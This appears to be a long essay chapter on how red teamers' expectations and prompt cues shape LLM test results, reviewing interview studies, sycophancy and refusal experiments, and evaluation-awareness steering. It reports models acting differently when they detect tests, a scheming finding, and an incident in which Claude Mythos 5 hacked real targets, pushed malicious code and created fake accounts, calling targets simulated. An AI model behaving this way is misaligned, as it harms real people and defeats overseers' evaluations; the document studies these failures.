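Most of what researchers know about red teamers' guesses comes from asking them. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people who were most active in online discussions of how to get round a model's restrictions, and asked each one to suggest others. They used grounded theory, a method in which researchers build an explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. They described red teaming as a manual, well-meant search for a model's limits, driven mainly by curiosity and fun, and identified 12 strategies and 35 more specific techniques.

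In these accounts, participants often started with a goal and then looked for a method. One participant had trouble thinking of things worth doing with a model but had plenty of ideas once someone supplied a goal. Some of the goals were well-known games, such as getting a model to recommend cannibalism. Participants also borrowed from each other's posts, and even members of a professional red team described going to Twitter to build up their methods. If Carla and Dan had followed the same Twitter accounts, they might both have tested drug interactions for that reason, and their agreement would have been less informative than it looked.

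Formal training might be another source of guesses. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty described red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. The other two saw it as detecting bad content, such as hate speech, and the interviewers attributed this view to the pair's training in language processing. That explanation is doubtful, because 14 of the 22 described their expertise as language models or language processing, and most of those 14 saw red teaming as a search.

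The interviews are stronger evidence of what the group left out. Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages, though several said longer conversations could reveal failures that a single message would not. None had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. One participant concentrated on illegal activity because it seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another, who was building a dataset about social stigmas, kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

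These opinions are about which harms matter, not how a particular model will behave, so they aren't an expectancy effect. But they do limit what testers try. Ten participants reused existing datasets, often along with their harm categories, so a tester with no opinion about a model can run a search that someone else's opinions shaped years earlier.

Personal experience can suggest much more specific probes. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, recruited 20 South Koreans who were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, a group that others often stereotype as less able. After a short training session, participants spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express these stereotypes. They recorded each attempt and gave an interview afterwards. They rated 52 of their own 82 attempts as successful,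 14 as ambiguous and 16 as unsuccessful.

Many of the probes came from participants' own lives. One participant who had worked as a private tutor had heard that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, so he built a scenario around such a parent. Participants thought that outsiders could not have asked such searching questions, but no outsiders attempted the same task, so this was not tested. Participants who were more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (correlation of .49). They may have written better probes or, since they scored their own attempts, they may have been quicker to see a reply as harmful.

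### What testers do when a probe works

Most of the participants in the study by Kim and colleagues struggled until they got their first harmful reply, and then improved quickly. They began to reuse whatever had worked, keeping the framing and changing the characters. Five of one participant's eight attacks were variations on role-play. This shows that early results affect what people try next. It does not show that expectations were responsible, because the participants were gaining skill at the same time and the researchers had given them a hint card that included role-play.

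Testers who already have a guess can be satisfied by very little evidence, as a contest at an American university shows. Guo, Venkit and colleagues, in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, invited students and staff to submit prompts that drew biased output from any AI tool. In three weeks in 2023, 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts, and the researchers later interviewed nine of them. One suspected that models neglect same-sex couples, asked ChatGPT for ten love stories and found no same-sex couples in them, which "confirmed my assumption". But if one story in twenty featured a same-sex couple, a batch of ten would still contain none about 60% of the time. Another participant ran a more informative test, comparing pictures of academics at a conference, at a computer science conference and winning awards, and found that the award winners were all men.

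Guo and colleagues also checked whether the entries were reproducible by running tidied versions of 66 prompts many times on nine models. They counted 53 as reproducible, but the standard was lenient because, for prompts that asked for a piece of writing, a single biased reply from any of the nine models was enough. The entries therefore show that models can give biased replies, but 53 out of 66 is not an estimate of how likely they are to do so.

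Many of the attacks that Inie and colleagues heard about had no clear stopping rule, and the attacker stopped when the output seemed good enough. One participant complained about people who find a prompt that produces toxic output, run it a hundred times, get twelve toxic replies and claim that the model is 12% toxic. That number describes only one prompt, which the tester kept because it had already worked. Another participant, asked whether any model could be provoked into misbehaving, could not remember ever failing.

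### A few testers can supply most of the attacks

Crowd exercises recruit many people partly in the hope that their guesses will differ. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes one of the largest early collections, a set of 38,961 attacks that the AI company Anthropic published. Some workers kept returning to one easy area of risk, and about 50 of the 324 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Those 50 averaged more than 600 attacks each, compared with fewer than 30 for the rest. The collection therefore mostly reflects what about 50 people thought was worth trying.

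Ganguli and colleagues assigned models to workers at random and did not tell them which model they had. This prevented workers from testing one model harder than another because of its reputation, which would have biased comparisons between models. It could not correct for workers' beliefs about AI models in general, which they would bring to every conversation. Workers also wrote a short description of their plan before each attack. These descriptions show what workers intended to try, but not how likely they thought it was to work.

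Testers also varied in a small, more recent study by Kim and colleagues. The 20 participants averaged 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes, but one failed at every attempt. Because they chose their own chatbots, scored their own results and made only a few attempts each, we cannot tell how much of the variation came from their guesses. Skill, the choice of model, how strictly they scored and luck could also have contributed.

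### Amateurs and professionals

None of these studies gave amateurs and professionals the same model and compared what they tried, so any comparison between the groups is partly inference. Inie and colleagues interviewed both and found that professionals were looking for ways a model fails, while hobbyists often wanted to make it obey. Guo and colleagues found that their non-experts relied more on knowledge of society and less on technical tricks than experts do. However, they took the experts' methods from published research, which probably favours technical methods because those make better papers.

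Incentives may also influence what testers try. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked models in their own time because they enjoyed it, and many also valued the attention they got from sharing results online. The contest run by Guo and colleagues offered prizes of up to $1,000 and chose winners partly by popular vote. Online attention and popular voting both favour striking output, so an amateur may look for outrageous replies and ignore dull but dangerous ones. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers for each completed set of five conversations, which rewards speed and may encourage people to repeat whatever is quickest.

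Amateurs often know a model well as users. In the study by Kim and colleagues, amateurs could pick the model they knew best, and about three quarters of the contest entries came from ChatGPT. A professional may also know how earlier versions failed and what the developer has changed since. This knowledge should help a tester find old faults that have returned, but it may draw attention away from new ones.

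Hobbyists working alone have no instructions, so they test what interests them. Professionals usually have a brief, which can make them cover subjects they would otherwise skip. One person interviewed by Inie and colleagues described drawing up a grid, with attack methods along one side and characteristics such as race, gender and age along the other, and working through the combinations. The grid stops testers from spending all their time on a favourite combination, although someone still has to choose which methods and characteristics to include.

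Most of those interviewees had no organised way of keeping track of their prompts or the replies, though many thought they should. The study doesn't report the two groups separately on this point, so it doesn't show whether professionals kept better records. A formal exercise can log every conversation automatically, as Ganguli and colleagues did. Without such a log, testers have to rely on memory, and they probably remember successes better than failures. A contest that accepts only successful prompts also leaves out the failures, so nobody knows how many attempts each entry took.

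None of the studies measured pressure to report a finding. Amateurs can abandon an unsuccessful attempt without telling anyone, so the attacks they publish will be mostly successes. Professionals usually have to hand in a report. An outside contractor may worry that a report with no findings looks like poor work, while an employee may know that colleagues hope for a clean result before a launch. Researchers also have a reason to want successes, since a paper about a new attack is easier to publish if the attack works.

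Professional testers are not necessarily less biased than amateurs. They may keep better records and follow a broader plan, but they also know more ways to make a model fail as they suspect it will, and much of their experience consists of remembering what worked before. Only a direct comparison could show whether their training makes their guesses more accurate or just more confident.

### When a strong expectation helps

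An experienced red teamer might object that strong expectations, which lead testers to weak spots as Ana's suspicion did, are exactly what an employer is paying for. Klayman and Ha provide some mathematical support for this. Suppose that a model fails on a small share *b* of all possible requests, and that the tester suspects a share of the same size. Let *z*₊ be the proportion of suspected requests that the model in fact handles safely, and *z*₋ the proportion of unsuspected requests on which it fails. Then

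*z*₊ = *z*₋ × (1 − *b*) / *b*

If *b* is 5%, *z*₊ is 19 times *z*₋, so a probe in the suspected area is 19 times as likely to reveal a mistake in the guess as a probe anywhere else. When failures are rare, testing where one expects them is a good way to check the guess as well as to find failures.

Suppose the tester suspects 5% of requests, the model fails on half of those, and these failures make up half of the model's total. Forty random probes of the suspected area will find about twenty failures, while forty random probes elsewhere will find about one, so ignoring the suspicion would be foolish. But a tester who probes only the suspected area will never find the other half of the failures, however long the exercise lasts.

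This defence doesn't extend to testers who expect a model to be safe, even if they follow the same strategy as suspicious testers. If Ben believes the medical chatbot is robust and mostly asks questions he thinks it will handle well, the property he is looking for is a safe answer, which is common. Setting *b* to 95% in the same formula reverses the ratio, so his questions are 19 times less likely to reveal a mistake than the ones he avoids.

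The defence also depends on the suspicion being reasonably accurate. A plausible case comes from the contest run by Guo and colleagues, where a participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about religion and knew enough to notice when the answers were one-sided. But none of these studies compared equally skilled testers whose expectations differed in strength, so they cannot show how much the expectation itself contributed.

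A tester sent to look elsewhere at random would need many conversations to find one failure, about 38 in the example above. Adding a second tester with an equally good suspicion about a different area, as Dan would be for Carla, would usually take fewer. That works only if their suspicions differ, which is less likely when testers have the same training, reuse the same datasets and copy attacks from the same people online.

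## How models respond to cues in a prompt

Testers can ask about the same subject in many ways. Carla and Dan could each hold ten conversations about children's doses and get different results because they write their prompts differently.

### Why wording changes the answer

A language model produces a reply by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It bases each estimate on everything in its input, including the developer's hidden instructions, the conversation so far and the tester's latest message. The model receives a request and its phrasing together. Models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, in which agreement often follows a question that assumes its answer, and an apology often follows a complaint. A model that has learned to continue such writing well tends to reproduce these patterns.

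Later training can strengthen a model's responses to cues in a prompt. Developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined such comparisons in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Training on these comparisons rewards agreement even if no developer wants it. The five assistants the researchers tested repeated users' errors and wrongly admitted to mistakes when a user questioned a correct answer.

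Suppose a tester wants to know whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice about stopping blood pressure tablets. The safe answer is that patients should talk to a doctor first, because the tablets may be the only reason their readings are normal. Here are three ways to ask.

| Phrasing | Message | What a model could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Is it safe to stop taking blood pressure tablets once your readings are normal? | The writer wants information and has not shown which answer they would like. |
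| Leading question | My readings are normal now, so it's fine to stop my blood pressure tablets, isn't it? | The writer is probably a patient who thinks that stopping is safe and wants to hear so. |
| Accusation | You keep telling people to stop their blood pressure tablets once their readings are normal. Is that safe? | The writer thinks the model gives bad advice and may be checking up on it. |

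The leading question makes it easier for the model to agree with something unsafe. The accusation might make a model more careful, or the model might accept the claim about its past advice and defend it. Of the three, only the accusation reveals what the tester expects of the model.

The messages differ in content as well as tone, because the leading question adds a personal detail and the accusation adds a claim about earlier conversations. It is hard to change one cue in a message without changing something else, so researchers who study cues have the same problem.

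### Opinions that users state

One way round this problem is to test opposite suggestions, as Bhalla and Gligorić did. If adding a suggestion makes a model wordier or more cautious, it should do so in both versions, so the difference between them should reflect the direction of the suggestion. Since firmer wording produced more sycophancy, a patient who has decided to stop treatment should get more agreement than one who is only wondering about it.

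Agreeing with an opinion is different from complying with a request that a model might refuse. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, measured refusals directly in GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography of the user, followed by a sensitive request. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, usually five for each group, and a second model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

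Li, Chen and Saphra found that a user's stated politics shifted a model's refusal rate by about 30 percentage points. When asked for a right-leaning argument or policy, the model refused 44% of the time for users who had introduced themselves as conservatives and 76% of the time for liberals. For left-leaning requests, it refused conservatives 68% of the time and liberals 40%. Perez and colleagues (2022) had earlier found that large models tended to adopt the views a user expressed, and Li, Chen and Saphra concluded that refusals could be sycophantic too.

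These rates don't apply to requests in general, because the researchers kept only borderline requests, those the model had refused for at least one of 22 trial biographies but not for all of them. Red teamers also spend much of their time on borderline requests, so the selection is less of a drawback for them than for someone estimating how the model treats ordinary users.

Stated politics had no statistically significant effect on responses to requests for dangerous or illegal information (*p* = .18). An opinion may therefore matter mainly when the request is about the same subject. If so, a tester's political remarks would have little effect on the response to a probe about weapons, but a patient's belief that a drug is harmless could greatly affect the response to a probe about that drug. The experiment is several model generations old, so current models may produce different percentages.

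GPT-3.5 used more stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" when a conversation began without a biography of the user, but it did not refuse more often overall. With a biography, it was more likely to change the subject gently. A tester who counted only the stock phrases would have wrongly concluded that introducing oneself makes the model more compliant.

### Who the user appears to be

Red teamers often write in character, such as a patient, a pupil or a security researcher. They may choose a character because they expect the model to trust that kind of person, and the character then becomes a cue.

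In the GPT-3.5 experiment, users who introduced themselves as younger, female or Asian-American were refused more often when they asked for prohibited information. The model also treated fans of American football teams with conservative supporters somewhat more like conservatives, with a correlation of .42 across the teams. But Li, Chen and Saphra found that two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates for prohibited information. Some of the apparent effect of identity on those requests may therefore have come from incidental details in a few biographies.

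In a newer experiment, *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) had two small open-weight models write a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 unfinished sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, originally from Wikipedia. Three versions of the prompt included nearly the same biography, in which the user was a male sales executive who said he was Black, White or Singaporean. The other three had no biography, and the instruction was in standard American English, African American Vernacular English or Singaporean English.

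Of the two models, Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused, while Gemma 3 12B failed to complete the task 1,743 times. For 706 of the sentences, Gemma failed under some versions but not others. Haq and Saldías interpret these mixed results as evidence that the stated identity, not the subject, triggered the refusals.

The 32% of sentences with mixed results is weaker evidence of an identity effect than it looks. Each model gave only one response per sentence and version, and a model that picks its words partly at random can give mixed results even if identity has no effect. Gemma failed about 13% of the time overall. If every sentence had that same chance of failure in each of the six versions, about 57% of sentences would have mixed results by chance. That figure is too high because real sentences differ greatly in difficulty, but it shows that mixed results cannot simply be attributed to identity.

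Comparing the biographies gives more convincing evidence. The Black and White versions differed by a single word, and after adjustment for sentence difficulty, Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to fail for the Black user than for the White user. It was 1.8 points less likely to fail for the Singaporean user than for the White user.

Only 38 of these 1,743 failures were explicit refusals. The other 1,705 were evasions, a category that includes asking the user to provide the full prompt, so Gemma may sometimes have been confused about what the user wanted. Because the tasks were harmless, the experiment also provides little evidence about whether Gemma would help a Black user and a White user equally with something dangerous.

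Haq and Saldías also describe dialect as a kind of jailbreak, a way round a model's restrictions, but their counts support this less well. There were 630 evasions when the user said he was Black and only 116 when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, but there were 95 when it was in standard English with no biography. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the biography. Singaporean English led to 16 evasions, fewer than standard English, but the researchers wrote only one instruction in each dialect, so that difference could depend on the particular wording.

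When red teamers describe the user in a prompt, the description may change the reply in ways unrelated to the harm they are testing. If a tester adds "I'm a nurse" to half of her probes and finds more failures in that half, her finding applies only to those messages. To learn whether the model is more permissive with nurses in particular, she would also need to try other occupations in the same sentence.

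### Test awareness inside a model

A fake-looking web address or a company called Test Electronics Store might suggest to a model that the whole exchange is a test. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, studied what happens inside models when they recognise such cues. Their title refers to the idea that people behave differently when they know someone is watching.

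In one study, researchers started with pairs of requests that differed only in details that made the setting look real or invented. They collected the reasoning that the models wrote before answering and had another language model mark passages that mentioned a test. For each passage, they averaged the model's internal activity at every layer, and they trained a simple classifier to separate the test-aware passages from the rest. The classifier defines a direction in the space of possible internal activity. The further the activity lies in that direction, the more it resembles the activity behind a remark about being tested.

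The researchers steered a model called QwQ by changing its weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. They added a direction associated with awareness of evaluation, or subtracted it. To check that this worked, they counted how often QwQ mentioned evaluation when it responded to HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It did so 22.9% of the time before steering, 54.7% after steering towards awareness and never after steering away from it.

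The main experiment used 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required the model to use a tool. In one pair, the model had to forge an academic transcript from either Stanford University or a "Test University". A program counted the model as complying if it entered something in the tool's form, so no one had to interpret vague answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model complied with.

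| Model | Target of the task | No steering | Towards test awareness | Away from test awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2 | 56.3 | 28.8 |
| QwQ | Invented | 69.7 | 85.2 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1 | 22.2 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 | Invented | 37.5 | 42.2 | 68.0 |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Distill-Qwen | Invented | 20.8 | 40.2 | 15.4 |

Without steering, all three models carried out more tasks when the target was invented. Test awareness could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that the models may have been responding to the difference in harm. A forged transcript from a university that doesn't exist is less useful to a fraudster than one from a real university.

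Steering gives better evidence because it leaves the words of the task unchanged. When Abdelnabi and Salem steered QwQ towards test awareness, its compliance with tasks that had real targets rose by 20 percentage points. Distill-Qwen also became more compliant. Qwen3's compliance rose only from 20.1% to 22.2%, a difference of about three tasks in 150, but steering it away from awareness more than doubled its compliance with real tasks. Awareness seems to have reduced Qwen3's compliance and increased that of the other two models.

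The Qwen3 result has another possible explanation. When a model mentions a test, it often suggests in the same sentence that the user may be checking whether it follows ethical guidelines. A direction found from such sentences may capture some of this ethical doubt as well as test awareness. Subtracting the direction could then make the model more compliant by weakening that doubt, whether or not the model had been changing its behaviour because of the test. Abdelnabi and Salem acknowledge that the reasoning mixes several ideas, including recognising a test and recognising a made-up scenario, and that future work should separate them.

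Editing a model's weights is also a much stronger intervention than any prompt a tester can write. The experiment shows that something closely related to test awareness can change compliance, but not how much one fake-looking address would change it.

### More careful or more compliant

Other research confirms that a test cue can shift a model's behaviour in either direction. In the slides *The Challenge of Test Awareness in AI Evaluation*, Abdelnabi quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, which reports that the model recognised many of the company's tests and "would generally behave unusually well after making this observation". Abdelnabi also quotes a finding by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Scheming decreased when the researchers added thoughts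 about evaluation to a model's reasoning and increased when they removed them.

*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* found a shift in the other direction when it rewrote 371 role-playing tasks to look more like real use while keeping the same intent. Honesty increased by 12.63%, so the test-like versions brought out worse behaviour. Even a careful rewrite can change more than how realistic a task looks, so the cause of this shift is less certain than it would be with steering.

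One reason for the disagreement may be that there are different kinds of test. If a prompt suggests a test of ability, the right answer seems to be to carry out the task, but if it suggests a test of safety, the right answer seems to be to refuse. Abdelnabi calls the first pattern "please-the-examiner" behaviour. The same model might therefore become more compliant in one exercise and more careful in another. Evaluators cannot apply one correction for test awareness to all results if they don't know in which direction it distorts them.

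Apollo Research faced this problem in early 2026, when it had access to a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card that Abdelnabi quotes, Apollo found no serious misbehaviour, but the model very often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo decided it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

A model's reasoning doesn't always show whether it has recognised a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* took a model trained to behave differently in evaluations and steered it with a direction associated with recognising an evaluation. The model behaved more as it had learned to behave in tests, without a matching increase in remarks about tests. A tester who searches the reasoning for such remarks could therefore miss some of the awareness that affects the model's behaviour.

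The same work found that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on whether the scenario was realistic. If that holds generally, a red teamer who spends hours inventing convincing company emails may gain little if no real user would make the central request. Removing instructions for the model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness, even in capable models.

Steering may also help evaluators see how a model would act if it did not recognise the test. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* describes an experiment with a model trained on documents that said it used type hints, a harmless feature of the Python programming language, only during evaluations. Adding a steering direction made the model act during an evaluation as if it were in ordinary use. The researchers could tell that this had worked because they had trained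 the difference into the model themselves, whereas nobody knows beforehand how an ordinary model should behave when it is unobserved.

### Recognising the experiment

A model that recognises it is being tested may also work out what the test is for, which is what Orne meant by demand characteristics. The best figures on this come from social simulations, in which language models play the members of a group so that researchers can study things like cooperation or the spread of rumours. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) reviewed 576 such studies from 350 papers, gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, and asked each model to infer what the simulation was about. The models were right in 65.2% of cases.

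Models were best at identifying a study's purpose when its design was famous. In studies of strategic games and social dilemmas, they identified the purpose about 84% of the time. Even neutral instructions for such a game can reveal the purpose, because descriptions of the game appear in the models' training data.

An earlier pilot by the same team, using older models, found a recognition rate of 50.8%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the rise since then to more capable models. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the mix of studies changed along with the models. A fair comparison would give both generations of models the same instructions.

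The models had also been told to look for a purpose. A person who can name the purpose of an experiment when asked may not have been thinking about it while taking part, and the same may be true of a model. In a 1959 study that the review cites, Orne reported that the effect he was investigating appeared only in subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, but nobody has shown such a clear relationship in language models.

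Some evidence suggests that the design of these simulations affects their results. When the team repeated five of the experiments under stricter rules, several of the reported group effects disappeared or reversed. The models' ignorance of the experiments' purpose cannot alone explain these changes, because the rules also covered how the simulated people differed, what they remembered and whether their instructions told them how to behave. About half of the prompts in the review largely determined the outcome in advance.

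Models may recognise red-team prompts as easily as they recognise a famous game, particularly if testers take the prompts from published datasets. A model that saw a well-known attack in training might refuse it for that reason but comply with an unfamiliar request for the same thing. The review did not test this because none of its material was adversarial.

### Reasoning that the target is simulated

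A model might misbehave in a test because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. An accident gave researchers an unusual chance to study this. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left real internet access on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

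The institute then built simulated copies of the exercise and ran them repeatedly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

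The model's talk of simulation may have been an excuse for an attack it was going to make anyway, with its written reasoning having little influence on what it did. The invalid arguments and the answers to direct questions both fit this interpretation. But the replays really were simulations, and the model may have picked up signs of that and acted on them, even if it justified its conclusion badly. The answers to direct questions do not rule this out, because a model can answer a question about harm correctly and still fail to use the same information during a long task. Instructions that stress reaching the goal could make that failure more likely.

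A tester might try to cancel the cue by telling the model that the target is real. This would change little if the model's talk of simulation was an excuse, but it might reduce the attacks if the model was acting on signs of a simulation and believed the tester. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a problem even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that everything is simulated. That seems right for showing that the behaviour can occur, especially as the original incident involved real people, but it doesn't establish how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

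Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The attack rates do not show which explanation is right, because either cause would reduce attacks in a test. The effects would differ in real use, where awareness of being tested would not prevent attacks.

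### From a cue to an expectancy effect

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the cues themselves by writing the biographies, inventing the universities and editing the weights. None gave human testers different beliefs about a model and then looked at how those testers wrote. The experiments therefore support one part of an expectancy effect, that the prompt influences the reply, but do not test whether the tester's belief influences the prompt.

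A little arithmetic shows why the missing link matters. Suppose that testers use either leading or neutral wording. Let *q*₁ be the share of probes with leading wording among testers who distrust the model, and *q*₂ the share among those who trust it. Let *f*₁ be the model's failure rate under leading wording and *f*₂ its failure rate under neutral wording. If nothing else differs, the gap in failures between the two groups of testers is

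(*q*₁ − *q*₂) × (*f*₁ − *f*₂)

Experiments on cues estimate the second bracket, which is 20 percentage points if leading wording raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%. But if suspicious testers use leading wording in 50% of their probes and trusting testers use it in 40%, their failure rates differ by only 2 points, or less than one failure in forty conversations. If both groups use it equally often, it creates no gap, however sensitive the model is. In the example of Ana and Ben, wording accounted for four failures in forty, or 10 points. To produce that gap with this model, Ana would have to use leading wording in 50 percentage points more of her probes than Ben does.

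The first bracketed term could be negative if testers ask plainly when they think a model is fragile and apply more pressure when they think it is robust.

Cues in an experiment are also tidier than the ones people produce, because researchers usually make them clear and consistent so that their effects are easy to detect. A real tester might write a leading question, add a sceptical remark that points the other way, and mention a profession for no particular reason. These cues could cancel out, or add up if the tester repeats them over a long conversation.

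Logs from ordinary red-team exercises could provide part of the answer. Organisers could ask each tester, before their first message, how often they expect the model to fail, and later count the leading questions and accusations that the tester wrote.

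## How expectations build up over a conversation

Each reply becomes part of the model's input for the next turn and also affects the tester's opinion of the model, so a slight bias in the tester's opening message can grow over the conversation.

Suppose Ana opens by telling the medical chatbot that she has heard about its reckless advice. The chatbot apologises for any mistakes, although it has no record of any. Ana already thinks it is unsafe, so she takes the apology as an admission and asks how many patients it has harmed. The model's input now contains two accusations and the chatbot's apology, and the most likely continuation is a fuller apology, perhaps with an invented example. Ana presses for details, and after five messages she has something that looks like a confession, while Ben, who opened with a polite question about sleeping tablets, has a page of ordinary advice.

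The tone escalates only if the model picks it up from Ana and she picks it up from the model. Let *e* be the hostility that Ana's expectation adds to every message she writes. Let *k* be the share of the hostility in one message that returns in her next one, by way of the model's reply. Her first message then has hostility *e*, her second *e* + *ke*, her third *e* + *ke* + *k*²*e*, and as long as *k* lies between 0 and 1 the total approaches

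*e* / (1 − *k*)

If *k* is 0.5, the conversation ends up twice as hostile as her expectation alone would have made it, and if *k* is 0.9, ten times as hostile. If either side ignores the other's tone, *k* is zero and nothing builds up. *k* can also be negative, if the model gets calmer as the user gets angrier and the user then calms down in turn. Real conversations are much less regular, but an experiment on the loop would still need to measure both how the model responds to the user's tone and how the user responds to the model's.

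### The belief-priming experiment

In the closest thing to a direct test, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) gave ordinary people, rather than red teamers, different descriptions of the same chatbot (*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*). Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* describes the procedure. One group was told that the chatbot was a text-completion program without motives, another that its training had given it empathy, and a third that it was manipulative and would be nice only to sell a service. Everyone then chatted with it for 10 to 30 minutes and judged how well it would work as a mental health companion.

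One set of 160 people used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and another 150 used ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules. Within each set, all three groups used the same chatbot. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and said what they thought its motives were. The table shows the average ratings, grouped first by the message people received and then by the motive they perceived.

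| Motive | GPT-3, by message received | GPT-3, by motive perceived | ELIZA, by message received | ELIZA, by motive perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.59 | 4.37 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Manipulative | 3.81 | 2.38 | 2.02 | 1.35 |
| Caring | 5.13 | 5.17 | 1.83 | 3.13 |

The researchers chose which message each person received, so the first column of ratings is good evidence that the messages changed people's trust in GPT-3. Trust differed by 1.3 points between the "caring" and "manipulative" groups. The "caring" group also found GPT-3 more empathetic and better at giving mental health advice, though not clearly more helpful in general (*p* = .13). The messages had no detectable effect on trust in ELIZA.

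To tell whether the messages changed GPT-3's replies or only how people judged them, one has to look at the conversations as well as the ratings. Pataranutaporn and colleagues tracked emotional tone over the course of each chat using two programs, VADER and TextBlob, which score each message from −1 to +1.

Among GPT-3 users who perceived a manipulative motive, messages from both sides grew more negative, according to both TextBlob and VADER. Among those who perceived a caring motive, GPT-3's messages grew slightly more positive according to TextBlob (*p* = .04), but the trend narrowly missed statistical significance according to VADER (*p* = .06). In the paper's abstract, Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which user and AI reinforce the user's picture of the AI. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think the AI is caring become more positive towards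 it, which makes the AI more positive too. Neither program showed an upward trend in these users' own messages, although the users may have been friendlier from the start.

A bigger problem is that the trends are grouped by the motive people perceived, which the survey asked about after the chat. The conversation itself could have shaped that perception. A user whose conversation went badly might reasonably have concluded that the chatbot was manipulative, whatever the message had said. The ELIZA results show how misleading this grouping can be. The messages had no detectable effect on trust in ELIZA, yet people who perceived it as caring trusted it far more than those who perceived it as manipulative.

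The averages in the paper's supplement imply that only 16 of the 160 GPT-3 users ended up believing the chatbot was manipulative. MIT News reports that fewer than half of those told that the chatbot was manipulative believed it. This is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's statement that most people in every group had the experience the researchers had led them to expect. The significance tests treated each chat message as a separate observation, about 400 from each side, although the messages came from 16 conversations. The drift was also small, at most about a tenth of a point over a conversation of average length.

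The experiment therefore shows that a planted belief can change how people rate a model, but not that it changes the model's replies. It would be useful to compare sentiment trends across the groups as originally assigned, including people who didn't believe what they were told. If conversations in the whole "manipulative" group had turned more negative than those in the other groups, that would be good evidence of a loop.

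No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a current model. A related study, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), measured the beliefs of 470 people after they received messages presenting language models as companions, machines or tools. The "companion" message affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models. The other two affected people's trust and general feelings about the models, but not their beliefs about mental capacities. So short messages could still change beliefs about language models well after ChatGPT had made such models familiar, though these results don't show how the models replied.

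### LaMDA, Sydney and the TaskRabbit worker

Three conversations from 2022 and 2023 became famous as evidence of what language models are like. Readers can check how far a human led the model by looking at who introduced each idea.

Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, had been testing the company's LaMDA model for hateful and discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient, and in June 2022 he published an interview that he and a collaborator had conducted with it. Early in the interview, Lemoine said he assumed that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA agreed. Lemoine thus introduced the idea of sentience, in a form that made agreement easy. Later he asked what LaMDA was afraid of, which assumed that it had fears. LaMDA brought up being turned off, and when Lemoine asked if that would be something like death, it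 agreed. The published text is an edited compilation of several sessions, so it isn't a reliable record of how the conversation developed.

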